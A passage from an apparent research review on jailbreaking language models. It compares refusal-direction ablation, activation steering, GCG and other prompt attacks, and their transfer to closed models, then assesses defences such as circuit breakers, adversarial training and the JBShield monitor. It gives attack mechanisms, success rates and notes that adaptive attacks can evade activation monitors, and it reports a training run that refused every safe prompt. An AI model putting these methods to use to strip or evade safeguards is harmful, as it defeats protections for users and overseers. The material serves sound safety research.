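- Token probabilities: the attacker also sees how probable the model made the possible next words. An attack called Simple Adaptive Attacks uses these to search for added text.
- Gradients: the attacker can calculate how small changes to the input would change a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a certain opening.
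- Reading activations: the attacker can record the model's internal state, which is enough to train a probe or compute a mean-difference vector.
- Changing activations: the attacker can add to that state, or remove part of it, while the model runs.
- Editing weights: the attacker can change the model permanently.

Anyone who has an open-weight model and the hardware to run it has all six levels of access. The levels are still worth separating because many methods need much more access during preparation than during use.

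| Method | Access needed to prepare it | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a probe or refusal direction | Reading and changing activations | Changing activations during every reply |
| Altering the outputs of attention heads | Reading and changing activations | Changing activations during every reply |
| Removing the refusal direction from the weights | Reading and changing activations, editing weights | Text only, with the edited copy |
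| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Editing weights, directly or through a fine-tuning service | Text only, with the fine-tuned copy |
| Subspace rerouting | Gradients and reading activations | Text only |
| Editing a prompt with guidance from activations | Reading activations | Text only |
| GCG | Gradients | Text only |
| Simple Adaptive Attacks | Token probabilities | Text only |
| Rewording by another language model | Text only | Text only |

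Researchers preparing a steering method usually change activations as well as read them, because they choose a direction and strength by testing candidates on the running model.

Run-time steering needs control of the model the whole time it generates text. Piras and colleagues list this as a limitation of their attacks, which don't directly apply to models available only through an interface. But once they had chosen layers and margins for a model, they used the same settings for every request, whereas GCG and Simple Adaptive Attacks need about 1,000 passes through the model for each new request.

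Methods that need more access to the model don't always succeed more often. Piras and colleagues compared steering with both prompt attacks on nine instruction-tuned models. Simple Adaptive Attacks, which needs only token probabilities, succeeded on 68% of requests on average, while GCG, which needs gradients, succeeded on 26%. Removing one refusal direction, which requires control of the activations, averaged 54%. Only the two versions of the push past the boundary clearly beat Simple Adaptive Attacks, with 88% for the every-token version and 92% for the single shift.

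That lead depends partly on one model, a version of Mistral trained to resist attacks on its activations. On this model, Simple Adaptive Attacks reached 1.6% and the single shift reached 83%. Without it, Simple Adaptive Attacks average 76% and the single shift 93%. Piras and colleagues also tuned their own method but ran the prompt attacks with default settings, so the gap could be smaller in a fairer test.

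### Text prepared on one model and used on another

A rerouted prompt is ordinary text, so an attacker could prepare it on one machine and send it to a model on another. In the easiest case, both machines run the same open-weight model, and the text should work on the hosted copy too unless the host has changed something around the model. Even a different system prompt may change the results, so Winninger and colleagues used the same one throughout.

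But an attacker who holds the weights could usually get the harmful answer from their own copy. Sending the text to a hosted copy helps only if that copy offers something the attacker lacks, such as access to a company's data or hardware.

Closed models are the more important case. An attacker can't use a closed model's internals to prepare text, so they have to prepare it on a different model, and it has to work on the closed one too. Winninger and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between their four small open models.

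| Prepared on | Tested on Qwen2.5 1.5B | Tested on Llama 3.2 1B | Tested on Llama 3.2 3B | Tested on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | not applicable | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33% | not applicable | 16% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 0% | not applicable | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 0% | 0% | not applicable |
| No added text | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the 12 pairs, the best rate is 33%, the average is 7%, and six pairs are at 0%. The probe version's texts succeeded on 80% to 91% of requests on the models they were made for.

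Even these figures overstate the method's effect, because Qwen answers 12% of the requests with no added text. Texts from Llama 3.2 3B barely raised that rate, and texts from Gemma lowered it. Only four of the 12 pairs have rates clearly above the rate with no added text, and one of those four is at 6%. The paper doesn't give the number of requests or specify which version of the attack produced the texts, so the smaller differences mean little.

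Winninger and colleagues' only explanation for the poor transfer is that the attack is "surgical". The way a search selects its text suggests a more detailed one. Let $\Delta_A$ be the change that a text makes to a request's component along the refusal direction of model A, and $\Delta_B$ the change it makes in model B. Suppose that the average text changes nothing, that both models react with about the same spread, and that the relationship is roughly linear. The expected change in B is then

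$$E[\Delta_B \mid \Delta_A] = \rho\, \Delta_A$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' reactions across all the texts the search might try.

Suppose a request has a component of 3 in both models, and each model refuses if the component is above zero. A search over thousands of texts on model A finds one that lowers the component by 5, to $-2$. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the expected drop in model B is only 1, so the component falls to 2 and B refuses. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the expected drop is 4, so the component falls to $-1$ and B answers.

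The correlation is probably low for strings of unrelated tokens. Models from different developers usually split text into tokens differently, so the chosen tokens may not reach the second model intact. Their activations also have different numbers of entries and no shared coordinates. Rerouting also requires the text to move activations at several layers of one particular model.

The correlation should be higher for text that works through its meaning, because a request placed in a story reads as a story to any model trained on similar text. This would fit Winninger and colleagues' expectation that a search favouring more natural wording may improve transfer. It might also fit their results for Llama 3.2 1B, the only source model whose texts had some success on all three other models, since some of its very short texts formed nearly sensible phrases. However, the researchers don't report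 whether those phrases were the ones that transferred.

Similar training doesn't guarantee transfer between models. Texts from Llama 3.2 1B worked on 16% of requests with the 3B version, but none worked in the other direction. The experiment covers only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and leaves open how well text rerouted on a large open model, or on several models at once, would transfer.

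### Using an open model to attack closed ones

In *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also used an open model's activations and got much better transfer. They prepared prompts on Llama-3-8B and sent them to other models as text. A GPT-based judge scored the replies for 200 HarmBench requests, and only the highest score counted as a success.

The prompts succeeded on 76% of requests with Llama-3-8B itself and on 77% with Llama-2-7B. On eight other open-weight models, including three with 70 billion parameters or more, they did better than every rival method, by 12 to 30 percentage points. For five of these models, the researchers also prepared prompts directly on the target. The transferred prompts did equally well on Llama-3.1-8B and lost at most 8 points on the others. (The largest loss was from 70% to 62%, but no model has a direct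 rate of 70% in the paper's main results, so the exact loss is uncertain.)

The results were less one-sided on the four models the researchers treated as closed: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The new method came first on two of them. On a third, ReNeLLM, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, matched or beat it. On Claude, ActorBreaker did better by spreading the request over a conversation. Neither ReNeLLM nor ActorBreaker needs access to any model's internals.

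Using the target model's internals seems to account for only a small part of the new method's success too. Most of the gain came from an initial rewording by another language model, a step that doesn't use the target's activations. The edits guided by activations and attention added less. When the researchers chose where to edit at random instead of by attention weights, success fell by 0 to 6.5 points on the six models they attacked directly.

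This agrees with the correlation argument, since rewording works through meaning and should affect many models similarly. The paper's main results don't test whether activations help against closed models, which would require sending those models the same prompts with and without the guided edits.

Making more attempts per request also raises the success rates. Wang and colleagues prepared 25 versions of each request and counted the best reply. On Llama-3-8B, a single version succeeded only about 14% of the time on average. ActorBreaker did better on Claude with only three conversations per request. Winninger and colleagues don't say how many attempts lie behind their transfer rates, so it would be unwise to compare the two studies' figures directly.

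The closed models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. None of the studies compared here tests a closed frontier model from 2026 with text prepared using an open model's internals. Such text could be more successful or less successful on the newer models than on the older ones, and the ranking of the methods could also change.

DeepSeek-V3 doesn't really belong in the closed group, because its weights are public. Wang and colleagues attacked it only through text, but someone with enough hardware could download it and change its activations. Limited hardware also kept them from running the full attack on the largest open models, so they relied on prompts prepared on the smaller one. In practice, an attacker without much hardware can attack a very large open-weight model only through text, at least until someone else publishes an edited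 copy.

### What open weights give away

A developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who uses it and for what. Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Filters that check prompts and replies offer little protection for open-weight models, since whoever runs the model can leave them out.

Someone who holds a model's weights can prepare an attack on the same copy that will answer, so it doesn't matter if the attack transfers poorly to other models. They can also try another method if the first one fails. Some recent models keep most of their refusals when one direction is removed, but someone with the weights can still push the activations further or fine-tune the model. A safeguard would have to withstand all of these methods, separately and in combination.

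The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, writes that safeguards can be "quickly and cheaply removed" from open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026) reports tests of 21 popular open-weight models, run with the non-profit research group FAR.AI. The researchers were able to defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.

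In the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, lead researcher Saad Hossain says that available defences don't yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe after someone modifies it. The paper behind the announcement, *TamperBench*, covers fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering, so its results don't measure steering alone.

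Several defences try to stop an attacker from teaching a model harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. But Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretrained models already contain a good deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to jailbreak the model, without teaching it anything. If so, blocking one kind of access gives little protection when the attacker still has all the others.

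Edited copies also give the benefits of full access to people who lack the skill or hardware to prepare an attack on the model themselves. In pilot tests of models' resistance to terrorist misuse, described in the same CTC Sentinel article, Hadley found almost no guardrails left on edited copies.

### What an interface protects

A company that serves a closed model controls the machine it runs on, so ordinary users cannot steer the model at run time or edit its weights. The company can also withhold token probabilities, limit the number of attempts and block accounts. These measures can make prompt attacks harder, since many of them depend on repeated attempts.

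The protection is weaker if the interface offers more than text. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which changes its weights without revealing them. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning easily removed the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Those models are old, and a company can inspect the fine-tuning data or withdraw the service, but a customer may still be able to change how a model responds to harmful requests without ever seeing its activations.

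Withholding a model's internals also protects only that model, and other developers may release the weights of one nearly as capable. In a May 2026 analysis, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

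The estimate is imprecise. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 158.2, with a range of about 155 to 166, so the ranges overlap. The gap also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, they will soon have the abilities that only closed models have today, and anyone who holds their weights can use every method in the table. Guarding a closed model's internals would then delay misuse of those abilities by months. The delay could be longer for the most dangerous abilities, because a general index doesn't measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a network. It could also be longer if few people can run the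 largest open models, or if removing their safeguards makes them noticeably less capable.

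## Defences that act on internal representations

Besides withholding a model's internals, developers can try to make its internal states harder to exploit. Most such defences change the weights, either by training the model to withstand disturbed activations or by spreading its safety behaviour across more of its parts. Others monitor or correct the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

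### Training against internal attacks

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The method is also called representation rerouting, but it is unrelated to subspace rerouting, the prompt attack described earlier. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy with two penalties:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_0, h)\big), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h_0 - h \rVert$$

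Here $h_0$ is the original model's activation and $h$ is the new model's activation on the same text. The first penalty applies to harmful text and falls to zero once the angle between the two activations is 90° or more. The second applies to harmless text and keeps the model close to its old behaviour there. The harmful text includes answers as well as requests, so the defence should still act after a jailbreak has made the model start answering.

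In the running example, training could move the harmful activation $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$ or to $(-4, 3)$, both at right angles to it. The fitted probe scores $(4, -3)$ at 0.4, just inside the refusal region, and $(-4, 3)$ at $-2.4$, well inside the acceptance region. Yin and colleagues describe circuit breakers as rerouting harmful activations towards refusal, but the first penalty only requires the activations to leave their old direction. Later layers have never learned to turn such states into useful answers, so the model may produce incoherent text instead of a refusal.

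Piras and colleagues attacked Mistral-7B-RR, which was trained with circuit breakers. Ablating the refusal direction succeeded on 8.8% of requests. Their two margin methods, which push activations past a probe's boundary, succeeded on 80.5% and 83.0%.

The 8.8% is weak evidence for the defence, because ablation did even worse on Llama-2 7B and Phi-4, which have no circuit breakers. The high figures probably arise because the attacker trains new probes on the defended model's activations after its weights are final. These probes can find the new boundary if refused and answered requests still form separate groups in the activations. The single-shift attack also made this model much worse at science questions, so circuit breakers may reduce the quality of harmful answers even when they don't prevent them.

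Refusal feature adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2024, prepares a model for ablation. During fine-tuning, code removes the component along the refusal direction $r$ while the model processes harmful requests $x$, and training rewards the model for refusing anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\log P_\theta\big(\text{refusal} \mid x,\; h \to h - (r \cdot h)\,r\big)\Big]$$

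where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In the running example, the model would have to refuse when its activation is $(0, 4)$ instead of $(3, 4)$, so it would have to rely on the second entry or on information that later layers collect.

Simulating ablation takes much less compute than searching for adversarial text. Training a model to resist ablation may also protect it against adversarial prompts, since at least some adversarial suffixes reduce the component that ablation removes. But the training only covers setting the component along one direction to zero, not pushing the state past zero or along a different direction.

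Latent adversarial training searches for the disturbance instead of fixing it in advance. At each step, it looks for the shift $\delta$, up to a chosen length $\epsilon$, that makes refusal least likely, and trains the model to refuse despite that shift:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} -\log P_\theta\big(\text{refusal} \mid x,\; h + \delta\big)\Big]$$

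The length $\epsilon$ is hard to choose. The activation $(3, 4)$ is only about 2.2 units from $(1, 3)$, the average for harmless prompts. If training covers shifts of up to 3 units, it also rewards refusal at activations that look harmless. If it covers only 2 units, the 5.8-unit push from the earlier example is far outside the training range. A real model can also use the harmful words still in the prompt to tell the cases apart, and its training can include harmless requests that it should answer. But protection against larger shifts may still make the model refuse more harmless requests.

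### Robustness from refusing everything

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, measured the cost of a related kind of training at several points along the way. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with R2D2, a method that comes from the HarmBench project. R2D2 keeps a pool of adversarial prompts and updates some of them with GCG as training proceeds, so the attacks change along with the model. Its training objective adds three terms:

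$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{toward}}$$

The first term rewards good replies to ordinary requests. The second makes harmful answers to the adversarial prompts less likely, and the third makes a fixed refusal more likely. For comparison, another copy of the model received ordinary fine-tuning without adversarial prompts.

They tested attacks in two ways. In the fixed test, they generated one set of adversarial prompts and gave it to every saved version (checkpoint) of the model. In the adaptive test, they optimised new prompts against each R2D2 checkpoint, using GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. They also measured refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound harmful, and had people rate replies to 60 harmless requests.

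| Measure | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks succeed, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Fixed attacks succeed, ordinary training | 50.5% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| New GCG attacks succeed, R2D2 | 0% | not tested | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| New AutoDAN attacks succeed, R2D2 | 0% | not tested | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused, R2D2 | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
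| Safe XSTest prompts refused, ordinary training | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Harmless requests at least partly answered, R2D2 | 0% | not tested | 63.3% | 86.7% |

At step 50 no attack worked, but the model also refused every safe XSTest prompt and all 60 harmless requests. Refusing every input would have produced the same results. Later the model became more useful, but attacks began to work again.

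Testing with fixed prompts hid much of this loss of protection. At step 250, attack success on the R2D2 model was 3.5% with the fixed prompts and 41.5% with new GCG prompts. By step 500, new GCG prompts succeeded more often on the R2D2 model than the fixed prompts did on the model with ordinary training. Lan and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks on the model with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much protection R2D2 still provided.

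They also examined how training changed the refusal direction by finding, at each checkpoint, the mean-difference vector that best controlled refusal without greatly disturbing safe prompts. Between steps 100 and 250, the best vector moved from a late layer to an early one. The vectors from different layers and token positions still lay almost entirely along one main direction, so there was no sign that training had built extra, independent ways to refuse. The amount this main direction turns is a poor measure of robustness, because it turned further under ordinary training (by up to 53 degrees, compared with 43 under R2D2) even though the ordinarily trained model was easier to attack.

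Ablation made the R2D2 model more likely to refuse, although it makes refusal less likely in most other models. At step 500, removing the best direction lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25% to 0.3%, and removing three directions lowered it to zero. Removing three also raised refusals on XSTest from 22.8% to 96.8% and reduced the share of fully helpful replies to harmless requests from 25% to 3%.

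Perhaps this model refuses by default and answers only when it has some sign that a request is safe. If the early-layer direction carries that sign, removing it would bring the old refusals back. Lan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they describe the ablations as a way to study the model, not as a defence to deploy. They tested one model, with one training run for each method, so other models may behave differently.

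### Spreading safety over more of the model

If refusal depends on a few attention heads, training might make it depend on more of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads in four chat models by the size of their output along the refusal direction. Switching off the highest-ranked heads made the models give harmful answers much more often. In one example, with 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off, Llama-3 8B answered a request it had previously refused. The ranking ignores whether a head promotes or opposes refusal, so some of these heads may not support safety.

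One defence aims to spread refusal across many attention heads. While the model learned to refuse harmful requests, half the heads were randomly switched off at each training step and the output of the rest was doubled. All heads stayed on for harmless requests. Suppose refusal needs a total of more than 4 units from the heads. If one head normally supplies 10 units, it is switched off in half the training steps, and refusal fails each time. If ten heads normally supply 1 unit each, the total after doubling is 4 or less in only about 5% of steps. Training therefore favours spreading refusal across many heads.

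The researchers tested the trained models with four prompt attacks. Before training, the attacks had produced harmful answers from the four models in 38% to 100% of cases. Afterwards the rates were between 0% and 2% for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen, but higher for Qwen2, where one version of AutoDAN still succeeded 21% of the time. As the Mistral study shows, such low rates are most informative about security when the attacks are re-optimised against the trained model.

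Training had small side effects. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points, and the largest drop on any of seven ability tests was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on ARC. Llama-2 refused 81% of a set of harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them, up from 79% before training. The other three models refused slightly fewer than before.

It is less certain that spreading safety over more heads caused the improvement, because the researchers mainly compare the trained models with the originals, which had not received the extra refusal training. A comparison with models given the same training with every head left on would show how much randomly switching heads off adds.

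Harmful answers increased more slowly in the trained models as the researchers switched off more heads, which supports their account. But this measure can overstate safety, because a judge would normally count a reply as safe if it says that the model didn't understand the request. When they switched off 200 heads in the original Qwen, 46% of its replies began this way.

Even if safety is spread over many heads, they all write to the same residual stream. In the example, ten heads writing 1 unit each produce the same total as one head writing 10 units, and an attacker who changes the stream afterwards can remove that total in one step. Spreading safety over heads should therefore help more against attacks on particular heads than against steering.

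Teo and colleagues, who had linked clear concept directions to activations with many entries, designed two defences against steering that use fewer dimensions. To support this approach, they derive a bound on the capacity of linear classifiers:

$$\mathfrak{R}_N \lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

The left-hand side measures how well such classifiers could fit random labels on $N$ prompts. $D$ is the number of entries in each activation, and $L$ limits the length of the classifier's weights. Halving $D$ lowers the bound by about 29%.

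The researchers' first defence applies a random projection inside one attention head per layer, so the head compares tokens using fewer numbers. The second is a bottleneck, a pair of matrices between two layers that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions and then expands it again. After adding each defence, they fine-tuned the model on refusals. They also gave another copy of the model the same fine-tuning without the defence. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests when the researchers used a mean-difference vector to suppress refusal.

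| Model | Original model | Projection | Same training, no projection | Bottleneck | Same training, no bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3% | 94% | 66% | 95% | 55% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% | 90% | 37% | 82% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 11% | 89% | 14% | 23% | 8% |

Fine-tuning alone explains much of the gain for Llama-2, but not for the other two models. The projection protected all three models, while the bottleneck did little for Qwen2. However, models with the projection failed on many database queries, dialogue summaries and mathematics problems, though they still did well on text similar to their training data. Models with the bottleneck performed close to their original level on such tasks.

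The theory doesn't fully explain these results. The projection changes only which tokens one head per layer attends to, while the residual stream that the attacker steers keeps its full size. The bottleneck compresses the stream but leaves well over a thousand dimensions, and a refusal direction takes up only one. A lower bound on classifier capacity also doesn't imply that any particular steering vector will fail.

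In two-dimensional plots of Llama-2's activations, harmful and harmless prompts no longer formed separate groups after either change. With the bottleneck, other concepts such as truthfulness stayed separate, which fits its smaller effect on ability. The prompts could still be easy to separate along directions that the plots leave out. Training a probe on the defended model would be a better test, and it is worth running because such probes succeeded against Mistral-7B-RR.

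### Detecting and correcting harmful states

Internal signs of harm can persist after a jailbreak succeeds. Yin and colleagues used this to build a detector that reads those signs without further training. They report that it performs competitively with other detectors.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, use the same idea both to detect jailbreaks and to correct the model's activations. They compute a harm vector $v_{\text{harm}}$ from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and a jailbreak vector $v_{\text{jail}}$ from the differences between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. For a new prompt, the detector in effect calculates

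$$s_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad s_{\text{jail}} = \cos(h - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_{\text{jail}})$$

The two scores can come from different layers. The detector flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores pass their thresholds, so a plain harmful request goes to the model, which will usually refuse it.

In the running example, $h - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is $(3, 4) - (1, 3) = (2, 1)$. With a harm vector of $(1, 0)$, the score is about 0.89. An activation of $(1.2, 3.1)$ is ten times closer to the harmless average but gets the same score, because the cosine depends only on direction, not distance. The detector could therefore give a slight resemblance to harmful prompts as high a score as a strong one.

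When the detector flags a prompt, JBShield uses ordinary steering to bring refusal back. It adds the harm vector to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak vector. The size of each change is the average gap between the relevant groups of prompts. In the example, this gap is 4 units for the harm vector.

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open-weight models with nine kinds of jailbreak. It detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 95% on equal numbers of jailbreak and harmless prompts. They report that its correction lowered average attack success from 61% to 2%, although the figures in their table average 2.6%. Most of the remaining successes were on Mistral-7B, where GCG still worked 36% of the time. The defence lowered MMLU scores by less than 2%.

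MMLU is a weak test of whether the defence intervenes needlessly, because few exam questions resemble jailbreaks. A harder test used 850 AutoDAN prompts with the harmful request replaced by a harmless one. The detector should have let all of these through. It let through 91% to 97% on three models, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. On those two models, it seems to respond largely to the role-play around the request. People who write fiction or set up elaborate scenarios could therefore trigger the defence without asking for anything harmful.

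The main detection results also depend on the defender having seen the type of attack before, since the researchers calibrated the detector with 30 examples of each type. When they calibrated it on one type and tested it on another, using Mistral-7B, accuracy was above 84% in most cases. The exception was Puzzler, which hints at a request without stating it. On Puzzler prompts, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed jailbreaks and false alarms, fell below 0.2.

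Zhang and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks that took the defence into account. The text gives average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%, but the table shows 3.6% for the first. Success rates were higher on some models, with one attack succeeding 18% of the time on Vicuna-7B and another 14% on Mistral-7B. These attacks were designed mainly to overcome the correction, so they are a weaker test of the detector. An attacker who knows about an activation monitor may be able to evade it.

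### When the attacker controls the weights

JBShield and similar monitors run as code alongside the model, so, like filters on prompts and replies, they protect a model only when a company hosts it. The company can also recalibrate a monitor when a new attack appears, which takes about 30 examples for JBShield.

Defences built into the weights are present in every copy of a model, but they may fail against an attacker who can study a copy. The clearest example is circuit breakers, the defence used in Mistral-7B-RR. Prompts from Simple Adaptive Attacks almost always failed against this model, while steering with a margin usually succeeded. Circuit breakers could therefore be valuable on a hosted model, where users can send only text, but give little protection once the weights are public.

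There is better evidence that the projection and the bottleneck resist an internal attack, but only one that uses a mean-difference vector. Teo and colleagues published before Piras and colleagues showed how much more effective an attack can be with a trained probe and a margin. Training that spreads safety over more heads has held up well against prompt attacks and the removal of heads, but those tests don't measure how well it would resist steering of the residual stream.

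Someone with the weights can also remove refusal by fine-tuning, as Arditi and colleagues did with Llama-3 8B, and a defence that only makes steering harder does not prevent this. Lan and colleagues note that some researchers try to keep the refusal direction fixed while a model learns from new data. A company could use such a constraint when customers fine-tune a model it hosts, because the company controls the training. An attacker training their own copy would leave the constraint out.
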